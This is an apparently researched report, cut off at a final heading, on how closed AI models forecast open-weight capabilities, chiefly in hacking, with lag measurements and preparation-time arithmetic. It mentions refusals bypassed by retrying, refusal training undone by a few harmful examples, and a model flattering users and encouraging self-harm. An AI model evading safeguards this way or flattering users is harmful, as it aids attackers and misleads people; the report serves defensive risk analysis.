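# Closed frontier models as early warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do

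## Why a finding in a closed model is a forecast about open ones

A closed AI model stays on its developer's computers, and other people can use it, if at all, only through a service the developer runs. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output, so anyone can download, run and modify it. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that most developers don't release the training code and data. This hardly matters for misuse, since the weights are enough to run and modify a model.

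The most capable models have usually been closed, and open-weight models have tended to match them some months later. When tests show that a closed model can give substantial help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the finding is therefore also evidence about open-weight models that do not exist yet. If a closed model can break into a simulated company network today, an open-weight model will probably be able to do the same before long, and no company will be able to monitor who uses it.

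### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The developer of a closed model can combine several safeguards against misuse. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, look for suspicious accounts, ban users and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. Nearly all of these safeguards operate outside the weights, on machines the developer controls. Developers can publish filters alongside an open-weight model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can trivially switch them off.

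Refusal training remains in a model's weights when they are released, but a small number of harmful training examples can undo it, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) by Tse, Galeev and colleagues. Several of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, needed even less effort. Its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, says that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and that testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. Stripping out the safeguards takes more skill, but it only has to be done once. After a skilled team uploads the modified model, people with no skill at all can download it. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of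 open-weight text models of this sort already exist.

The most durable safeguard so far is to leave hazardous material out of the training data, because users can't restore a capability the model never learned. In some experiments, this clearly reduced how much models learned about dangerous biology. But one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss models was ineffective, and it is still unclear whether the method can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. So an open-weight model could match a closed one in general ability and still lack its dangerous capabilities, but defenders can't count on that.

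A developer can reverse the release of a closed model, but open-weight models have "no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. A few months later OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people came to download more than three million times a month. If that model had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the downloaded copies or made users install a corrected version. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which deters casual users but doesn't remove copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere.

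### What open weights are good for

Publishing a model's weights has large benefits, including for safety. Researchers often need the weights to study how a model works internally, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the best of its time. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so most of the world can adapt one to uses such as a minority language or medical note-taking only if its weights are published. An organisation with sensitive records can run the model on its own machines without sending anything to a provider, and no provider can alter or retire its copy. Security teams can also adapt a model to their own systems and use it to find flaws or respond to attacks.

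*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy in December 2026, also makes a political argument for open-weight models, calling them indispensable to activists who resist authoritarian governments. But authoritarian governments already use open models for surveillance, according to *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 forum post that still counts open models among the most important public goods.

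Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* is probably the best defence of open weights against concerns about dangerous capabilities. Nathan Lambert wrote it in April 2026, just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with unusual hacking ability. Lambert recalls that similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 faded. He also doubts that many people could run an open equivalent of Mythos, which he roughly guesses would need about a hundred data-centre chips and cost some $10,000 a day. He argues that it is untenable to leave the security of essential infrastructure to one private company's judgment, and that a country that banned open models would only let another country take the lead in them.

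The cost argument holds for the first months after a release and then weakens, because running a model of a given ability gets cheaper over time. In AISI's tests, an attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2, which got equally far. The fact that earlier warnings did not come true is even weaker evidence, and Lambert himself grants that the danger to computer systems is far more tangible this time.

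Supporters and sceptics of open-weight AI are closer than they sound in public. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) describes Anthropic as the industry's clearest sceptic and reports chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that nobody can revoke or update weights after release. But according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*, when Nvidia gathered 77 organisations behind a statement for open AI in July 2026, Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. The serious dispute is over what developers of a small number of very capable models should do before publishing them.

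One approach is to assess a release's marginal risk, which is how much it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. If it adds very little, there is not much reason to withhold it, although many small additions can add up to a large one. Another approach is to release in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then opened access through its own service, and published the weights last.

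For the forecast it is not necessary to decide who is right. It needs only one capable developer, somewhere, that goes on publishing weights.

### The inference and its origins

Set out in steps, the reasoning is short.

1. Testers find a dangerous capability in a closed model.
2. Open-weight models have so far matched closed ones after a roughly known interval, the closed-to-open lag, which runs from the public release of the closed model to the release of open weights that perform equally well on the same measure.
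3. So the capability will probably be openly available at about the date of the closed release plus the lag.
4. From then on safeguards will do little to hold it back, and defenders should start preparing now.

AISI's mid-2026 figure for the lag in hacking is four to seven months. At that lag, a capability that appeared in a closed model in March should appear in open weights between July and October, though this is not guaranteed. The forecast depends entirely on step 2, and a pattern in a few years of past releases would be weak support without a reason to expect that pattern.

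Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, supply a reason. They write the performance *p* that a developer gets for an investment of *i* dollars as

*p = f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Both conversions improve over time. The computation available per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for a fixed score in image recognition about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

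The same improvement lowers the price of any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and raises the performance a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect. Suppose a capability appears once performance passes a threshold. The developer with the largest budget gets there first. Mid-sized developers follow, by which time the largest has moved on to something new, and eventually individuals can afford it too. This holds for harmful abilities as much as for useful ones, so the largest developers will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues call the time before those capabilities spread to malicious or irresponsible actors a "critical period" for building up society's defences. They credit many of these ideas to a 2020 paper by Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe, which made the argument for data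 instead of computing power.

The model predicts the order of events but not the time between them, and Pilz and colleagues describe its curves as purely conceptual. The gap grows if leading developers keep raising their budgets and shrinks if there is a ceiling on useful performance. Publishing weights shortens the process, because everyone who downloads them gets the capability without paying for the training. A capability therefore becomes openly available when the best-funded developer willing to publish reaches it, which can be long before an individual could afford to. The order also has exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A dangerous tool that is similarly small and specialised could be released openly with no closed predecessor to give warning.

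*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) shifted the emphasis from slowing the spread of a capability to reducing the harm it does at any given degree of spread. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) connects this idea to the time gap between the best models and the widely available ones. Toner calls this gap an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

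Toner argues that a government can follow the most advanced systems by concentrating on the few developers with enormous computing clusters. But it has to control more and more people with smaller and smaller machines every year if it wants to keep a fixed ability out of reach, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. She concludes that trying to prevent the spread of such abilities indefinitely would be ineffective and oppressive. She does favour delaying it and improving forecasts of particular capabilities, because each lengthens the buffer.

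Not everyone thinks the buffer matters much. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, suggested in an exchange quoted in the February forum post that whoever controls the far stronger closed models of that time would detect and stop an attacker using an open one. The reply in the post is that this assumes surveillance on a scale nobody has proposed to build in time. Toner's position is in between and seems more reasonable. She expects stronger models to help defenders in some cases, but says somebody still has to put that help to use before the attackers catch up. Pilz and colleagues add that even a much better model might not find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker one helped to design.

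By 2026 the idea was in official use. AISI says it measures the gap between closed and open models partly because the gap provides a "preparation time", when defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before others get the same capabilities without the same safeguards.

### Counting the preparation time

How much time defenders get depends on four dates: when a developer first has the capability internally, when somebody tells defenders enough for them to act, when the developer releases the closed model, and when open weights with the same capability come out. Preparation time runs from notice to the open match:

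preparation time = date of open match − date of notice.

Where the developer does release the closed model, the same quantity can be built up from three intervals. The hidden lead is the time from internal possession to closed release. The lag comes next, from closed release to open match. The notice delay, from internal possession to notice, has to come off, because defenders cannot use time that passes before they know:

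preparation time = hidden lead + lag − notice delay.

Suppose a developer has a model with a new hacking capability in January, tells defenders in February and releases the model in March, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The hidden lead (January to March) is two months, the lag (March to August) is five and the notice delay (January to February) is one, so defenders have 2 + 5 − 1 = 6 months. Whether that is enough depends on the required time, which is how long a given protective measure takes. Six months is enough for a round of software repairs that takes four months, but not for replacing old equipment over nine months.

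If the developer never tells defenders anything, they have to find out some other way, and the sum changes quickly.

| How defenders learn of the capability | Notice delay | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tells them in February | 1 month | 6 months |
| They work it out from the closed release in March | 2 months | 5 months |
| They notice it in the open-weight model in August | 7 months | none |
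| They suffer an attack in October | 9 months | minus 2 months |

The March row is the best they can hope for without being told, and it assumes the public information about the model is good enough to act on. Notice can also come before anyone has the capability, which makes the notice delay negative and lengthens the preparation time. Toner thought in April 2025 that such notice had already come for models able to help novices make known pathogens, because developers' own tests indicated clearly enough that these models were coming.

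Estimates of the available time often differ because they start from different dates. AISI measures the lag between the closed and open models' public releases, which equals the preparation time only if defenders get notice on the day of the closed release. Lambert's estimate of 6 to 18 months starts when a capability exists inside a closed laboratory, so it includes the hidden lead. In their paper's summary, Pilz and colleagues count the critical period from when developers discover a capability, but in its conclusion they count from when developers disclose it. If a developer waits three months to disclose a discovery, the second period is three months shorter and the first is unchanged.

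### Four ways the forecast can fail

The forecast can fail through a wrong finding, an unstable lag, a hidden model or late notice.

A finding can overstate or understate what a model can do. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so success there may overstate what a model could do against a well-guarded company, and people may waste effort on a false alarm. Testers can also miss a capability if they put too little work into elicitation, the effort to bring out the most that a model can do, and then nobody starts preparing for it. Pilz and colleagues expect some dangerous abilities to be discovered only once a model is widely used.

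The lag may change, and a date calculated from last year's lag would then be off by the size of the change. AISI warns that its own measurement does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026. Toner raises a worse possibility, that someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking. Open models would then match closed ones without any new release to watch for.

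When a developer keeps a model for internal use, there is no public release date from which to measure the lag before open-weight models match it. Outsiders cannot test the model, and they may assume that the best public model is the best in existence. Anyone who knows the relevant dates can still calculate the lag, but defenders who do not know them would have no warning before an open-weight model with a new capability appeared.

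A warning can reach defenders late even when the finding is correct, the lag between closed and open models is steady, and the closed model is on public sale. Each month of delay leaves them one month less to prepare, and a vague warning does not end the delay, which lasts until they know enough to act.

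## How far open models trail closed ones and how this is measured

Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in 2026 range from two to ten months. For hacking, most are between four and eight months. The estimates vary partly because open models are further behind at some tasks than at others, but much of the variation comes from how evaluators measure the lag. Two evaluators can test the same open model and report lags that differ by months.

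### Matching release dates at equal scores

The simplest way to measure an open-weight model's lag is to count the days between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as high on the same test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for major open-weight releases since May 2024, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on a common scale. DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview, which was released in September 2024. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

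The measured lag between open and closed models depends on the date of measurement. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, first reached the same level. On 3 December, 29 days later, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and Raschka's count of the lag had risen to 93 days. The count goes up by one every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then it drops.

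Someone deciding whether to switch to an open model might care about the 93-day figure, which is the age of the closed-model performance they would be getting. A defender wants to know how long a new capability remains exclusive to closed models, which here was about 64 days, and this is the closed-to-open lag that the forecast needs. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, but attackers can download Kimi just as easily, so a capability becomes available to everyone once any open model reaches it.

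Release-day figures cover only the gaps that have already closed. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's chart with 368 points against Kimi's 337, and nobody could yet know how long an open model would take to reach 368. If a closed developer has just made an unusually large advance, open models may take much longer to match it than they took to match earlier ones, and data on past releases will not show this.

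### Putting many tests on one scale

A single test covers only some skills, and it becomes less useful as models improve. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that Z.AI's open-weight model got 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 got 100%. A far better model could hardly have scored higher, so the test can no longer measure the gap between good models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to compare models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the era in which it was made.

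Evaluators can add new tests when old ones stop being useful, but then not every model has taken every test, and a plain average would favour the models that took the easy ones. Psychologists faced the same problem with school exams. If one student gets 60% on a hard paper and another gets 70% on an easy one, an examiner can still place them on one scale, provided enough other students sat both papers to estimate how much harder the first was. Item response theory is a statistical method that does this by estimating every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, from the whole table of right and wrong answers.

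CAISI uses the simplest version. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + *e*^(δⱼ − θᵢ)).

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. These come to *e*^(θᵢ − δⱼ), so a given increase in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI stretches its published scale so that 400 points correspond to a factor of ten, the same convention that chess ratings follow. For models A and B,

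odds for A ÷ odds for B = 10^((points of A − points of B) / 400).

If one model is 400 points ahead of another, it has ten-to-one odds, or a 91% chance, of solving a task that the weaker model solves half the time. Where the weaker model succeeds 10% of the time, the stronger one succeeds 53% of the time. Where the weaker model succeeds 90% of the time, the stronger one succeeds about 99% of the time. The same difference in ability can therefore look like 43 percentage points on a hard test and 9 on an easy one, which is a good reason not to compare raw percentages across tests.

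CAISI fitted its overall scale to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, and a separate scale to results on hacking. To calculate an open model's lag, it finds the earlier closed model with a similar position on the scale and compares their release dates.

The method describes each model by one number, as if tasks had the same order of difficulty for every model. A model that is excellent at short tasks and very poor at long ones gets a middling number that fits neither, and this weakness matters for hacking.

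Some evaluators measure a task's difficulty by the time a human needs to complete it. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, did this for hacking tasks, fitted item response curves across five benchmarks, and used them to estimate the length of task that a model completes half the time. The evaluation organisation METR had introduced this measure, the time horizon, for AI models in general. An open model's lag is then the time since closed models first reached the same horizon.

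### A gap in months and a gap in points

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the gap in months and in points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. In a May 2026 update, it reported a gap of four months and 8 points for the period since January 2026.

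For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The number of days between the two dates is that day's gap, and Epoch averages the gaps over the whole period. This average includes the waiting time between open releases, so it corresponds to something between Raschka's 64 and 93 days, not to the release-day lag alone.

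The measured lag depends heavily on what counts as "not significantly better". Because scores on the index are uncertain, Epoch redraws its benchmark results at random many times, refits the index each time, and counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws. An open model can therefore count as level with a somewhat lower score. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six, a larger difference than the change between the October and May reports.

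Closed models also improve in jumps, and an open model's score usually falls between the scores of two closed models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. That put it between GPT-5 (150.0), then eight months old, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), then five months old. Raschka's rule measures the lag from the release of the first closed model at or above the open model's score, so it would put Kimi K2.6 five months behind, even though it had not yet matched Gemini 3 Pro. Lags measured this way, including the 64 days, are therefore a little too short for predicting when open models will equal a particular closed one.

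The gap in points is how far the best open model scores below the best closed model on a given day. The gap in months is how long ago the best closed model had the same score as that open model. The gap in months also depends on how fast closed models improve. An 8-point gap equals eight months if the best closed score rises one point a month, and four months if it rises two. When closed models start improving faster, the gap in months can shrink even if the gap in points stays the same or grows.

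Defenders need to know both how many months open models trail closed ones and how many points lower they score. The lag in months helps estimate when a closed capability is likely to become open, and the gap in points measures how much capability attackers without access to closed models lack until then. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind in hacking when it came out in June 2026. Yet on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into working attacks, it earned 21% of the available points, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, earned 57%.

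Most other general estimates of the lag are longer than Epoch's. CAISI places GLM-5.2's overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months, nearly twice the general average, on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The test is narrow, with 60 photos of three pieces of furniture, but the result suggests that an index can hide large differences between skills.

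### How far behind in hacking

AISI's July 2026 study, the source of the four-to-seven-month figure, uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the hardest eight would normally need an expert with over ten years of it. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

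The other kind is the cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's main example, "The Last Ones", is a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been among the best hacking models of its time.

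AISI gives the range results less weight because it has few ranges and because a model may stall either from lacking the hacking skill for the next step or from losing track of a long plan. The six-to-ten-month gap for models released between January and September 2025 is also harder to check than the 2026 figures, since it comes from internal tests that AISI has not published in detail. AISI's follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the gap has broadly held since July.

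All of these comparisons give each model the same number of tokens, but the price of those tokens varies widely between models. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. A comparison at equal spending would probably show a shorter lag. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI did not run the open models on the developers' own services, so the real costs may differ.

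CAISI independently tested GLM-5.2 at about the same time and also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. That is a lag of four months in hacking, compared with six in overall ability. A forecast based on a general index would have predicted this level of hacking ability about two months too late.

The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.2 did worse on longer tasks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) places the model in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overall, with comparable technical depth on short, well-defined tasks. But it solved nothing in a suite of multi-stage attacks. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in and then failed to carry the attack further, while the three closed models did better from start to finish. This is consistent with the stall at step 11 of AISI's range, and makes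 it more likely that the model lost track of its plan there than that it lacked hacking skill.

GLM-5.2 is the open model that the most evaluators have compared with closed models whose release dates are known, so its results give a fair idea of how much the measured lag depends on the test.

| Test of GLM-5.2 (released June 2026) | Closed models with comparable results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI's own coding comparison | between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months at most |
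| AISI, 70 narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking scale | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall scale | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, 32-step range | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| Irregular, multi-stage attacks | behind GPT-5.2 | over 6 months |

Indices that combine several hacking benchmarks give some of the longer estimates of the lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that lag for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index in October 2026. CAISI estimated that the same model was about four months behind.

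Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, applied the time-horizon method to 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. The time horizon of the best models had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could at the time.

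The longest estimate of the lag from benchmarks is about eight months, with a range of 5.4 to 10. It comes from *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review whose authors include researchers at the US standards agency NIST. They took every model since 2024 that had set a new best score for its kind on one of twelve security benchmarks and plotted the scores by release date. They then fitted one trend line to the closed models and another to the open ones, and measured the lag as the horizontal distance between the lines. Fitting a trend uses more releases than matching one pair of models, but because the data go back to 2024, the estimate will be too long for the present if the lag has shrunk since then.

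Lbath and colleagues also measured the lag using real software rather than benchmarks. They dated the first documented case of an AI system finding genuine security flaws without human help and with most of its reports proving correct. Open-weight models did the same about ten months later, or nearly fourteen months later if expert accuracy is required. They rightly treat these figures as upper limits, because each includes the time it took somebody to use an open model in this way and publish the result. The ten-month figure ends in April 2026 with an agent running on Kimi K2.5, whose weights had been public since late January, so more than two months of the measured lag came after the model was available.

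### Why the estimates disagree

The largest known difference in measured lag is between public tests, whose questions anyone can read, and private ones. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The likely explanation is a mixture of contamination, where test questions and answers end up in a model's training data, and deliberate training on the kind of question the test contains. Epoch says its own estimate of the lag may be too short for the same reason.

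CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by six percentage points (75% to 81%) on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of bugs from well-known software projects, and by 36 points (42% to 78%) on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. Z.AI had said its model fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

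But contamination can't be the full explanation, because the two tests also rank the closed models differently. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench, 87% to 81%, but lost to it on PortBench, 61% to 78%. The tests evidently require somewhat different skills. Private tests also have faults. Several in the 17-benchmark comparison were only partly private, and OpenAI had access to one, the mathematics test FrontierMath. If that helped its models reach a score early, the comparison would overstate the lag. People who want to keep test questions secret also often run open models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores unnoticed.

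That last problem is part of a wider one. Testers may put less effort into drawing out an open model's full capabilities than an attacker would. AISI says it did no special tuning and probably underestimates open models slightly. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a custom prompt from Z.AI for its mathematics tests, and the scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI also ran the weights on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce some of Z.AI's published results, which rules out the worst configuration mistakes.

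Safeguards can distort the comparison in the same direction. CAISI ran its capability tests on the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, but it left in place GLM-5.2's trained refusals, which an attacker would remove. The effect was probably small here, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals.

Measured time horizons depend heavily on the token limit. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The difference is about 1.8 doublings, or as much as ten months of progress at the trend Lyptus found. Estimates from differently designed studies are therefore hard to compare. Peters put the horizon of the best models at six minutes in June 2025, with a single attempt at each task. Lyptus put it at about three hours for models released some eight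 months later. At the five-month doubling time Peters measured, the horizon would have roughly tripled over that period. The Lyptus estimate is thirty times higher, so most of the difference must come from the tasks and the set-up.

Giving both models the same token limit does not necessarily change the measured lag. When AISI repeated its narrow tasks with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million and with the full set of 96 tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones. On long attacks, however, the limit can affect the comparison. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 advanced together through the first eleven steps of the range, so a limit that stopped both there would have made them look equal. Short tests and low token limits therefore hide the weakness that Irregular found in GLM-5.2.

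Finally, there are few models to measure. AISI's published figures rest on two open-weight models, and a strong release a month earlier or later would have moved them by a month. This also makes it hard to tell whether the lag is changing. AISI's figures for the lag in hacking fell between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch's figures for the lag in general ability rose from three months to four, though the first covers almost three years and the second five months. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, and grew afterwards. The lag may have shrunk for hacking and grown for general ability, but none of these series is long enough to be sure.

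A reasonable estimate for 2026 is that open models trail closed ones in hacking by about six months, give or take at least two. The lag is closer to four months for short technical tasks and longer for attacks that require a model to follow a plan through many steps. These estimates cover only closed models that outsiders can test. Epoch and Raschka both warn that developers may have better unreleased models, which would make the lag behind the true frontier longer.

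### From data centres to home computers

Anyone can download a leading open-weight model, but few people own a machine that can run one. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters. CAISI ran it on rented data-centre chips at one byte (eight bits) per parameter, so the weights alone took up about 750 gigabytes of memory. A gaming graphics card has a few dozen gigabytes at most.

There is therefore a second lag, from the best closed models to equally capable models that run on consumer hardware. In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated it at a year or less. Epoch's ordinary closed-to-open lag then averaged three months, so a capability took perhaps another nine months at most to get from the largest open models to home computers. This subtraction is rough because the two estimates cover different periods. The consumer estimate is also more than a year old, and Epoch's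 list of its work on open models, which runs to the end of October 2026, has no newer one. The estimate doesn't cover the models of late 2026, many of which are too large for any home computer.

The second lag protects against some attackers more than others. Renting chips is easy, and almost any criminal could afford the $46 that AISI estimates for a long attack run with GLM-5.2. Consumer hardware matters more to people who can't pay for repeated runs or don't want a cloud company to have a record of their activity. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) makes a related distinction between the lag in release dates and the time a particular actor needs to get an adequate substitute by any route. A well-funded group could use a new open-weight model the day it comes out, while someone with only a gaming computer might have to wait most of a year for a smaller model that is equally capable.

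## Testing the forecast on the hacking capabilities of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed later that month. These two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In July AISI cautioned that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps. On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of a model that repeated them, at least in attacks on simulated company networks. Several people had predicted when this would happen, so the forecast can be checked, though only in this one case.

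### What AISI found in the spring

AISI tracks progress in hacking partly by time horizon, which here means the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time rather than half. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends.

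AISI could not say how much better, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens.

The cyber ranges were harder. In "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the attack on the company network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

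These Mythos results come from a newer version of the model than the one AISI first tested, and the newer version was clearly stronger. AISI points out that a later version of the same model can change estimates of what the best models can do. This complicates the forecast, which counts time from a release date, because part of the capability may arrive after that date.

### Was the finding exaggerated?

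If Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's hacking skills, defenders would have been preparing for a capability that did not exist yet, and any forecast of when it would spread would have been meaningless. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills that the debate had mixed up. Vulnerability discovery is finding weaknesses in software, and exploit development is turning a known weakness into a working attack.

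For exploit development, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one scale. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: three to thirteen months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). Sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview and that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no catastrophe. Epoch replies that some of the comparisons showing similar scores used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that others used benchmarks on which both models were already near the maximum score.

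The evidence on vulnerability discovery is much less clear. Epoch found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had just given selected companies up to $100 million in credits to search their software with Mythos Preview, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

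A penetration tester who reviewed the sceptics' arguments in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* calls the curl result real but not decisive, because Firefox and Palo Alto Networks reported the opposite. Epoch thinks the practical gain in discovery is mostly fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws are serious. That seems right, and the gain could still matter a good deal to a security team with thousands of reports to check.

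The two skills therefore need different forecasts. Closed models jumped ahead in exploit development in April, so it still made sense to forecast when open models would catch up. The sceptics' evidence on discovery is worrying, because if small open models could already recognise some of these flaws, defenders had little or no time left to prepare for that part of the capability. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security industry likewise told Anthropic that the threat was already here.

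### The dates people gave

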